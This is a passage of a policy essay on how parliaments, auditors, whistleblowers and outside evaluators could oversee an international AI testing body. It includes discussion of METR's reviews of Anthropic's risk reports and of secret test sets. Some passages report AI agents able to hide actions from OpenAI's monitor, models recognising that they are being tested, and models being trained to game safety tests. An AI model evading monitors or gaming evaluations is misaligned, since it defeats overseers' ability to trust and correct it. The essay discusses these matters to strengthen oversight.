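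The means of oversight also vary. *Controlling International Organisations*, by da Conceição-Heldt, Isidro and Knecht, compares monitoring and reporting with checks by courts and parliaments in the EU, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization. Of the four, only the EU has a parliament that can dismiss its executive. National parliaments would have to correct a global AI body through their governments.

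### How the UN scientific panel reports

The General Assembly created the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views.

This covers the first two steps, a report and a discussion. But the panel makes no recommendations that a government would have to accept or reject, and the resolution doesn't require governments to answer the panel's findings. National legislators can take part only indirectly, for example by asking a minister what their country's delegate said.

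A parliament could add the missing steps itself by requiring its government to submit the panel's report within a month and to state within three months which findings it accepts and what it will do about them. A committee could then compare that reply with the government's position on an AI body's next work programme.

### What the audit offices found

Auditors can examine records that legislators rarely have time to read. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve national audit offices used a shared set of more than 92 questions to study how well their own governments had prepared for AI. EUROSAI, the organisation of European audit offices, published the results in March 2026 as *Parallel Audit on AI*. The audit covered governments' use and promotion of AI, not tests of frontier models.

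Only five of the eleven countries that answered the question had a clearly defined AI budget. The others spread the money across ministries and broader digital programmes, which made it harder to compare spending with stated priorities. All the countries had a body responsible for AI oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Many reported higher productivity from AI projects but did not consistently monitor the results, and their measures tended to emphasise efficiency over service quality or risk.

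A parliament reviewing its country's contribution to an international AI body would face the same difficulty if the money came from three ministries under different names. Audit offices could help by asking every government what it paid, what its delegate proposed, and what the country received in return. Each office could report to its own parliament, and a joint report could show where the answers differed.

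Parallel audits take time and depend on cooperation. This one lasted about 19 months, and some offices could not answer every question. Publication of a separate national report remained unconfirmed for five of the twelve countries, so a parliament there might have the comparison but not the detail about its own government.

An AI body would also need an external auditor. Many international organisations appoint the audit office of a member state to this role. Auditors could check whether the body ran the tests in its programme and kept proper records, but they would have to hire specialists to judge whether a test measured a dangerous ability.

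### An AI observatory for parliamentary committees

Legislators need specialists too. On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution proposing a "European Parliament AI observatory", The Brussels Times reported. This administrative unit would support committees, including by evaluating the effects of AI laws already in force. The resolution also called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

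TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* noted that the resolution is not binding. The observatory would be budget-neutral, so its staff would presumably have to be moved from other work. Without people who have run AI tests, the unit could summarise an AI body's report but could hardly advise a committee on whether to believe it.

In June, the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) had asked for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Such a committee could hold hearings and vote on findings, while an observatory could prepare the questions and check the answers. The observatory's planned work concerns EU laws and institutions, so Parliament would have to explicitly extend that work to cover an international body.

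### What a reviewable report must contain

An AI body's report should list the tests it planned and those it completed, and explain every omission. Otherwise, even a well-staffed committee can't tell which tests are missing. The report should also name any developer that refused access, describe what the body had asked to see, and correct earlier results that turned out to be wrong.

Suppose the invented testing body from earlier planned four tests for each of four risks and reported that it had completed 16 of 16. That sounds like a perfect year. A fuller account might look like this:

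| Risk | Planned | Completed | Reason for the difference | Errors found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 4 | 7 | Extra tests replaced three that fell through | None |
| Biological misuse | 4 | 3 | A developer refused access to a version without safety filters | None |
| Loss of control | 4 | 2 | One refusal; one model released before testing began | One result invalid because the model recognised the test |
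| Discrimination | 4 | 4 | None | None |

Only one of the four planned loss-of-control tests produced a usable result. If developers released twelve models that year, the body had reliable evidence about this risk for only one of them. The extra cyberattack tests kept the total at 16 but could not measure loss-of-control risk.

The three missing tests would have taken 26 tester-months and their replacements took 15, so the body should also explain what happened to the other 11. If the testers spent them waiting for access, the committee should probably question the developers and the governments that regulate them, as well as the body's director.

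The body needs to report each result with the version of the model, the dates of the test and the release, and the kind of access the testers had. A test of a public chatbot may reveal little about what an attacker could do after removing its safety training. A test that finished a month after release could not have informed the decision to release the model. Some details would have to remain secret, but the body could still publish the number of tests it completed and the number of refusals.

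Legislators also need a measure of the body's work that doesn't depend entirely on its own account. Agencies estimate improper payments by rechecking samples of past decisions, which is a useful precedent. An AI body could ask outside evaluators to repeat a random sample of its tests each year and publish how many results were confirmed. Repeating one test for each of the four risks would take 27 tester-months, more than a fifth of the body's yearly capacity, so governments would need to fund this separately. Four tests are too few for a reliable yearly error rate, but combining several years' results would be more useful.

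Finally, the report should record what became of each request that legislators made after the previous one.

### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators as alarms

An annual report can arrive many months after a failure, and its writers may not know about every failure. A developer's employees might know that the company gave testers a weaker model than the one it planned to sell. Staff at the AI body might know that a director dropped an awkward test. Outside evaluators can notice that a released model does something dangerous that the body's tests missed.

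Legislators often can't verify a whistleblower's claims, but, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model, a visible sacrifice by the whistleblower can make the warning more informative. In 2024, for example, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing valuable shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher worried about the company's approach to safety, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his shares. His refusal showed that he was serious about his concern, though not that he was right. OpenAI later said it would not enforce the agreements.

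Legislators should not rely on people being willing to lose that much. In September 2025 California enacted a law that protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and the Paris signatories have promised confidential channels. An employee in one country might need to warn an AI body based in another, so members would have to agree that their secrecy and employment laws allow this.

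Outside evaluators can offer stronger evidence if others can repeat their tests. But an evaluator who works with a developer's permission may lose access after an unwelcome result, and one the developer pays has another reason to be cautious. Evaluators without permission can study only the public version of a system, and may break the company's terms of use by trying to make it behave dangerously. Governments could protect good-faith testing by law and pay evaluators from a fund that developers don't control.

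The two kinds of alarm work best together, with evaluators checking whistleblowers' claims. Suppose a committee receives 22 claims a year, two of which describe real failures. An evaluator confirms 90% of the true claims but mistakenly confirms 10% of the false ones. On average, 1.8 true claims and 2 false ones pass the check, so a confirmed claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. After a second check, independent of the first and equally accurate, about 1.6 true claims and 0.2 false ones remain. Nearly nine in ten confirmed claims are then true, but the committee misses slightly more of the real failures.

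Two checks therefore make sense before a committee publicly accuses a developer or demands the director's resignation. If a danger is urgent, the committee may need only one check, or none, before asking the body to run a quick test. The committee could set deadlines in advance, such as two days to pass on an urgent alarm and two weeks for the body to answer.

Whistleblowers inside the AI body need separate protection. International organisations usually have legal immunity, so a tester who loses a job for reporting a skipped test may be unable to sue in a national court. The founding agreement should give staff an independent place to appeal and let them take serious concerns to the external auditor. It should also require the auditor to tell the governing board and the relevant parliamentary committees how many such reports it received and how many it confirmed.

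## Overseeing secret results and tests that developers could prepare for

An AI body can't put everything it learns into a public report. A result may reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit, or how a developer trains its models. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them. Most international organisations can be more open. The World Bank, for example, can publish its rules for assessing a dam's environmental effects without making the assessment less accurate.

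### Secrets in the results

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company, which makes the Claude models, keeps some safety information from the public. The information could help malicious actors, or it could be commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training.

These reasons justify different periods of secrecy. A weakness in a safeguard is dangerous mainly until someone repairs it, and software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A training method can stay valuable for much longer. Commercial secrecy is also easier to abuse, since a developer can describe an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

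A review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents shows how little of what evaluators find may reach the public. In July and August 2026, two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

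Publishing the exploit before the flaw was patched would have been reckless, but a legislator who read only the summary could not tell what was missing or whether the repairs worked. Parliaments overseeing an AI body could ask for a date by which an independent reviewer must check the repairs, and a later date for publishing the details.

### Training for the test

A developer can prepare for a test of safe behaviour by training its model to pass the known questions. For a test of dangerous abilities, it can train the model to refuse or fail the known questions, even if the model would still help a user who worded the request differently. Developers can also train on test questions by accident, because published questions spread online and end up in the text that developers collect for training.

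Companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

One way to check whether developers prepared for a test is to keep part of it secret. Suppose the invented testing body writes 200 requests for dangerous help, publishes 100 of them at random and holds back the rest. A model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the published requests and 28% of the secret ones. Its overall rate of 16.5% would meet a limit of 20%, but its rate on the secret half would not. The gap of 23 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a gap of 5 points easily could be. A committee could learn from these figures, without seeing any of the secret requests, that the published score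 was misleading.

Secret questions become less useful with repeated testing, however. When testers send them to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record them. The body would need money to keep writing new questions, or an arrangement to run models on computers that the developer can't monitor.

A model may also recognise that a test is artificial even if it has never seen that test before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Keeping tests secret does little to solve this problem, which calls for more realistic tests.

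Results are hard to check when too much about a test is withheld. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises documenting how a test was set up so that others can reproduce it. Even the choice between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can change a score. An AI body could give the full setup to a few independent evaluators and publish a description that leaves out the questions.

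### What the body can publish

Most decisions legislators would make about the work programme can be public. A developer who knows that biological misuse will take 30% of testing time still doesn't know which questions to expect.

| Subject | Public | Held back | When to release more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Risk areas, shares of effort, minimum coverage | Which models will get which tests | When testing ends |
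| Methods | The harm in question, standard of evidence, margin of error | Questions, tasks and answer keys | When the body retires a test |
| Access | Kind of access, refusals by developers | Techniques for getting past safeguards | After repair, if the technique no longer works |
| Results | Tests completed, conclusion for each risk | Unpatched weaknesses, trade secrets | After repair, or when an independent reviewer rejects the claim of secrecy |

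If the body can test four of the year's twelve models for loss of control and names them in January, the developers of the other eight will know that their models won't be tested. If it instead draws the four by lot shortly before testing, each model has a one-in-three chance of being tested, and a developer with three of the twelve has about a 75% chance that at least one of them will be. Legislators can set the number of models and approve the lottery in public. Specialists might give the most capable models a higher chance, because a purely random draw could miss the one that worries them most.

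### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Independent reviewers can examine secret evidence and publish their conclusions. In its risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

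METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

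Both sides rated the risk "low", but their disagreement about why matters. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, it may stay low for the next model, but if the current model just isn't capable enough to do much harm, the risk could rise with the next one. A committee that knew only the rating would not know how soon to ask for a new one.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

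A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and drew on much more internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said AI had made Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. If a legal duty took effect at 2, legislators would want to know that the estimate was this close, which the public version did not show.

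METR also published a longer study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company redacted much of the evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. In a statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR warns that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

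That warning is useful because it tells readers how much they are taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also tells readers this, but it could state that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Anthropic has since given reviewers firmer rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, and those in the upper two can publicly challenge redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR has six people in the top tier. Their access is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

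Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is socially close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but developers give it access and free use of their models. An international body with a legal right of access could remove the threat of revocation. It could also choose the reviewers itself, although it would recruit from the same small field of experts.

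### Six committees and a 72-hour notice

Legislatures already have committees that hear secrets in closed session, mostly about intelligence. Some can publish findings after the government removes sensitive passages. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked whether such committees could oversee cyber weapons that choose their actions without human approval each time. They propose that a government notify a committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive deployment that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had checked who was responsible and whether the operation was proportionate.

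The committee could then privately question the people who did those checks. Malik and colleagues reason that writing a false summary takes little effort, but several officials would struggle to keep a false story consistent under follow-up questions. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this idea in secret oversight. Their notice is also meant to make patrols more attractive to legislators, who would respond to a dated event instead of searching for problems.

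To see who could receive the notice, they scored six bodies on legal access to secret material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings and a remit covering AI or cyber operations. The table gives two of these scores and the main obstacle for each body.

| Body | Legal access | Power to compel | Obstacle to the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | The committee and prime minister must agree that an operation is not ongoing |
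| US intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Military cyber operations follow other rules |
| Australian intelligence committee | Yes | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| French intelligence delegation | Yes | Limited | The law excludes ongoing operations and government instructions about them |
| German oversight panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | No | The remit omits the armed forces' cyber units |
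| Indian defence committee | No | No | No legal right to secret briefings |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American pair of committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today, and only for covert action under intelligence law. Five of the six have some form of access and can meet in private, but the notice would concern a particular operation that is under way or about to start, and several of the relevant laws exclude such operations. Malik and colleagues explain this pattern as a political bargain in which governments accepted scrutiny of secrets on condition that legislators did not second-guess current operations.

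The conclusion depends on how one reads the statutes. The British law also lets the committee consider an ongoing operation if the prime minister asks it to, and consider information that agencies volunteer. A willing British government could therefore probably send the notice, but the committee could not require it to.

The researchers did the scoring themselves. As a check, they had three copies of a language model score the bodies separately and also answer whether each body could lawfully receive material on a particular current or planned operation. All three copies gave the same score in 30 of 36 cases, but they matched the researchers' scores exactly only 53% of the time, usually because the researchers had been more generous. On the added question, all three gave a clear yes only for the American committees. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and the researchers say this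 check does not replace a second human scorer.

Malik and colleagues look to Canada, which they did not score, for a better rule. Canada's committee can review a security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would cause harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would also require immediate notice, so that a record exists outside the government while the review is delayed.

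### From cyber weapons to AI tests

A government decides whether to use its own cyber weapon, whereas an AI body would test products that companies want to sell. Testing a commercial model is not normally an intelligence operation, so the exclusions for ongoing operations might not apply. The committees' rights of access might not apply either, because the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science department and an international secretariat is outside every national committee's remit.

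Intelligence services often share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission, and members of an AI body would probably want the same protection for what they share. A British committee with clearance for British secrets might then be unable to see results about an American company's model. The founding agreement would have to let members share results with a designated parliamentary committee and set the security rules for doing so.

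A 72-hour limit could be enough for a result that arrives a month before release, but useless if the developer publishes the model's weights the next day. A better rule for serious results would require notice within 72 hours of the test or before release, whichever comes first.

When the deadline for giving notice starts matters as much as how long it is. Malik and colleagues recognise that a government could avoid their notice requirement by never formally making the finding that triggers it, so they tie the duty to the authorisation. Staff at an AI body could similarly delay reporting an alarming result by calling it preliminary. The deadline should therefore run from the end of any test run that scores above an agreed mark, even if staff want to repeat the test.

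Regular summaries are not enough, because legislators can't tell from a total of completed tests that one result should have delayed a release. The US defence department briefs Congress's defence committees on military cyber operations every quarter, but it must also notify them in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive operation.

### Accountability behind closed doors

A committee that meets in secret can obtain information and question officials, but it may struggle to impose the consequences that accountability in Bovens's sense requires. In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about a secret programme of warrantless surveillance. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully because he could not consult staff or lawyers. He kept a copy locked away.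 The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

Committees can also impose consequences without publicity. The American intelligence committees can cut or restrict secret programmes through classified funding provisions. A parliamentary committee overseeing an AI body could privately tell a minister that it would oppose the next contribution unless the body repeated a doubtful test. Without expert staff who have clearance, the committee would be in Rockefeller's position. A committee can thus hold officials to account without speaking publicly, but voters can't tell whether it does, because the public record would look the same either way.

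The committee therefore needs the right to publish a short statement that neither the developer nor the minister can veto. In it, the committee could give the number and dates of the notices it received, whether it agrees with the body's public conclusion, and whether evidence the public can't see affected its view. The statement might read: "We agree that the risk is low, but withheld evidence makes us less confident in the monitoring." That would have conveyed METR's main disagreement with Anthropic without describing any weakness. If only one developer had released a model recently, the committee might have to wait a few months to avoid revealing too much.

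Even a frank public statement doesn't let other scientists examine the evidence. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment, which is a reason to keep the secret category small and review it every year. Countries also differ in who could see the results that stay secret. If an AI body shared them only with committees that already have legal access to such material, India's defence committee would get only the public statement.

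## Which legislators have a claim to set priorities

Legislators need a reason to help choose what a testing body tests, rather than leave that to ministers and scientists, even if their committee can see all of the body's secrets. The usual reason is democratic, and it rests on three claims. The first is that a body's priorities affect how well different people are protected, because testers mostly find the dangers they look for. The second is that the people who must live with such a choice should authorise it, at least through their representatives. The third is that a later review can't authorise it, because the body has already acted. If all three claims are true, legislators should have a say in advance, however thorough the later reports and hearings are.

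### Whom the tests protect

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France convened the meeting and argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The invited speakers included Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

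A former official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, objected in IPS Journal that the briefing had left out AI's consequences for workers, society and the economy, which can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. The former official cited algorithmic discrimination, harm to young people's mental health and online violence against women, and supports the institution that the Norwegian and Finnish leaders proposed, but wants its evaluations to consider AI's effects on people too. The Council's mandate could hardly have covered all this, and many members warned against intruding on the work of other UN agencies. The founders of a testing body could give it a broader mandate.

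The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* complains instead that talk of a future catastrophe distracts people from AI that already does harm by following orders. Its main example is Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Testing commercial models for loss of control would not help with such a system, because the danger comes from what its users want. But people outside AI companies also fear catastrophe. The article cites the data scientist David Shor's figure that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

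This dispute is partly about facts. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's dangers from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, complained that people talk as if AI will either end everything or pose little risk. Better evidence could narrow these differences, but people who agreed on every probability could still want different tests.

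Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that models' bad medical advice in one language kills 1,000 of its 5 million speakers each year. The body can test for only one of these dangers. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the disaster adds about 1 in 8 million to an average person's yearly risk of dying, while the bad advice adds 1 in 5,000 to each speaker's risk, 1,600 times as much.

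Anyone who wants to protect the most exposed people first would choose the language tests. Someone else might choose to prevent the disaster, because a society might not recover from 10 million deaths at once, as it could from the same number spread over 10,000 years. That would protect everyone, but it would leave the speakers of that language with a risk that the body could have reduced. So priorities do seem to distribute protection, even when a danger threatens the whole world.

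### Who should authorise the choice

It is harder to say whose authorisation the body needs, because its rules would bind developers and governments but its mistakes could hurt anyone. If only the people bound by a decision must authorise it, most citizens would have a claim only through the national laws that put the body's rules into effect. If everyone a decision might affect has a claim, it is hard to exclude anyone on Earth, as the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 about affected interests in general.

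In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that debates about AI governance concentrate on good and bad outcomes and risk overlooking how people make the decisions. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks properties it would need to be legitimate. They accept that outcomes matter too, so their argument is compatible with a critic's objection that a fair procedure does little good if the body misses a model that helps someone start an epidemic. But the objection does mean that a body can't earn legitimacy through consultation alone.

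Public services also distribute protection without asking parliament. Hospital staff decide which patients a surgeon sees first, and food inspectors choose which kitchens to visit. Legislators authorised the service and its general rules, and most people consider that enough. By the same reasoning, legislators might need to approve a testing body's principles but not each test. But general approval is worth less if the founding text avoids the question, as the IAEA's Statute did.

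### Approval after the event

In law, an act can sometimes be authorised after it has happened. If an agent signs a contract without permission, the client can usually ratify it later, and it then binds the client as if the agent had had permission from the start. Voters do something similar when they re-elect a government whose decisions they had no chance to approve in advance.

A later review can authorise some decisions but not irreversible ones, because ratification only means something if refusal was possible. A client who refuses to ratify a contract made by an agent normally escapes it, and the agent has to deal with the other party. But once a developer has published a model's weights, a parliament's refusal can't reverse the publication. Routine testing can still be changed, so a committee that examines how the body divided last year's testing among risks and lets it continue has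 authorised next year's programme, at least informally.

Legislators can also approve priorities in advance without really agreeing to them. If they approve a share of testing time without knowing what the tests can detect, they are like a patient who signs a consent form without knowing the risks of the operation. They would learn much of what the tests can detect from reviews of earlier tests.

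### Long chains and indirect control

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, doubted that voters could control an international organisation even if legislators had a say in advance. In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, Dahl (1999) concluded that such an organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued that citizens already find it difficult to control their own country's foreign policy and would probably have less control over a system that many countries share. He thought that if the chain of delegation is long enough, citizens have in effect given their control away. He accepted that a country might still join for the benefits, but wanted it to weigh the loss of democratic control against them.

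If Dahl is right, a parliament's instructions could make an AI body look democratic without making it so. The best reply is that staying out of an international body would not give a country democratic control over AI. A Kenyan voter has almost no influence over a company in California, with or without such a body. If Kenya joined one, its delegate would have a vote on which dangers to test for, and its parliament could question the delegate. This would fall well short of democracy, but it would give Kenyans more control over AI than they have now.

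Speakers at the UN in September also invoked democracy but drew different conclusions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that governments accountable to their people must shape the most important decisions, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council against drifting towards global governance. Many American conservatives have similarly argued for decades that one elected government pays more attention to its citizens than an international organisation can. Altman's statement doesn't settle whether legislatures or ministers should decide, since both can answer to voters.

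In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004), the Princeton political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argues that critics hold international organisations to a standard that no country meets. He compares these organisations with real democracies, where most citizens know little about most policies and organised interests often capture regulators. Real democracies also keep some decisions away from voters, for instance where the work requires expertise or where a majority might violate a minority's rights. Moravcsik argues that an international organisation deserves the benefit of the doubt if it does about as well as the national systems it partly replaces. He finds that the European Union passes this test because elected national governments control it indirectly, its institutions check one another, and the European Parliament has modest but growing powers.

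An international AI body could easily meet this standard, because national AI testing isn't very democratic either. In Britain, a minister acted without asking Parliament when he stopped the AI Security Institute from focusing on bias. An international board that published its draft programme and voted on it would probably be more open.

Parliament could pass a law requiring the institute to test for bias, but no single parliament can rewrite an international programme. Voters also have very little indirect control here through elections, because few people base their vote on AI testing.

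The political scientists Andreas Føllesdal and Simon Hix raised a deeper objection in 2006. They argued that people form their political opinions partly by listening to parties that compete for power, and that EU policymaking lacks this contest. Without it, a policy can match public opinion simply because nobody has heard a serious case for an alternative. For example, if delegates agree an AI testing programme by consensus in a closed meeting, most people will never find out that the board could have tested for discrimination. A debate in parliament might not change the programme, but it would give the opposition a chance to propose another.

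Moravcsik also describes a complaint from social democrats that bears directly on the September dispute. They object that the strongest international institutions promote trade and protect creditors, while national governments are left to look after social welfare alone. An AI body that tested for biological weapons and left discrimination to national regulators would divide the work in a similar way. This might suit countries with capable regulators, but in countries without them, perhaps nobody would test for discrimination. Moravcsik advises checking such claims against evidence before accepting them, and researchers could start by counting how many countries now test AI models for discrimination.

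### Independence and credible promises

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian scholar of regulation, saw distance from elected politicians as an advantage. A government can promise to enforce a policy for ten years, but the next majority may abandon it. The promise is more believable if an independent agency enforces the policy. In *The rise of international parliamentary institutions* (2018), Rocabert, Schimmelfennig and colleagues summarise Majone as arguing that governments give autonomy to an agent that strongly prefers the agreed policy, so that it can defend the policy when they waver. They add that parliaments can't easily play this role, because an election may change what their members want.

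Like the case for the European Central Bank's independence, this argument supports keeping politicians out of judging models more than out of choosing priorities. Majone distinguished policies that make society as a whole better off from policies that take from some people to give to others, and thought elected majorities should decide the second kind. The hypothetical choice between testing for a global disaster and testing medical advice in one language is partly of the second kind, because testing for one risk leaves people exposed to the other.

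A follower of Majone could answer that legislators would not keep the two separate. A parliament that wanted to protect a local developer could cut the testing time for the risk that the developer's models handled worst, and call this a choice of priorities. The danger is greatest after results come in. Favouring one company would be harder if legislators set the shares of testing time a year ahead, before anyone knew which models the body would test or how they would score.

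### When international bodies strengthen democracy

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2007) argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* that an international organisation can improve democracy inside its member countries by limiting the power of special interests, protecting the rights of individuals and minorities, and helping people deliberate together. They argue that trade institutions, for example, promote policies that favour the broad public over special interests seeking protection. A tariff can be worth a lot to a few producers, who lobby hard for it, while costing each consumer too little to notice.

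Frontier AI has a similar imbalance. A few rich companies have strong reasons to influence their governments, whereas the people whom a dangerous model might harm are numerous and scattered. An AI body could help a parliament by giving it test results that don't come from those companies. It might do this even if legislators had no say in its priorities, which somewhat weakens the case for prior approval.

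Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, accept that international organisations can raise people's welfare and help states coordinate, but doubt that they improve democratic procedure. They argue that these organisations can harm democracies by being highly political, rather than by being remote or technocratic. The Paris text of November 2026 illustrates the worry, since ten companies and only six states were among its first signatories. Developers can lobby internationally as well as at home, and an AI body that relied on them for money and access might increase their influence.

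Both effects are possible, and evidence from trade can't show which would be larger for AI. Keohane and colleagues' argument also covers only well-established democracies. A country without free elections may join the same body, but it has no democratic procedures that the body could improve.

### Whether the public cares about procedure

Legitimacy in the philosophical sense differs from public acceptance. People may accept a body that neglects a minority, or reject one that consults everybody. Acceptance still matters, because governments will find it hard to fund and obey a body their voters distrust.

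Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg reported a survey experiment in 2019 on what makes people consider an international organisation legitimate. Respondents in four countries on different continents read about organisations that varied in how they made decisions and what they achieved, and both influenced their opinions. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security ones, and the range was narrowest for climate organisations. People might see an AI body as an economic organisation if they associated it with jobs, or as a security organisation if they associated it with weapons.

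In a survey experiment published in 2022, Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between designs for a reformed UN. Many favoured giving control to bodies that would represent citizens more directly. But respondents' choices also depended on whether a reform would increase or reduce their own country's influence, so people who favour more direct representation in general may resist a version that gives their country fewer votes.

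However, respondents in both experiments were shown the descriptions, and few people will read an AI body's rules of procedure. Rocabert and colleagues cite evidence on the UN that people extend their confidence in national institutions to international ones. If this also applies to an AI body, involving parliaments may increase public acceptance mainly in countries where people already trust their parliament.

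### National parliaments and the European Parliament

The case for giving legislators some say in priorities is reasonably strong, but it leaves open which legislators should have it. National parliaments have the most direct claim, because voters elect their members and can remove them. They also have practical powers over money, treaties and their country's delegate. Those powers don't guarantee that the whole parliament decides, however. Daugirdas warns about instructions that reflect the wishes of one well-placed senator.

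However, a national parliament answers only to its own voters. Danish legislators have little electoral reason to care whether a model gives bad advice in Swahili. If every parliament instructs its delegate according to its own voters' interests, the programme may combine the interests of member countries reasonably well but still neglect people whom no member represents.

The European Parliament represents voters in 27 countries, and its members sit in political groups instead of national delegations. If the EU joined an AI body by treaty, Parliament would almost certainly have to consent. But it would be an awkward fit for the 20 countries that issued the September call for a new institution, because only eight of them were EU members. Parliament doesn't represent people in Australia, Kenya or Canada, and it does represent people in the 19 EU countries that had not signed at launch.

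| Legislators | How they get their seats | Influence on an AI body | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National parliament | Usually national elections | Treaty, money and one delegate | People in other countries |
| European Parliament | Direct elections in 27 countries | Consent if the EU joins, and part of the EU's budget | Members outside the EU |
| Typical international assembly | Selection by national parliaments | Information and advice | Little power to change a decision |

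### Assemblies attached to international bodies

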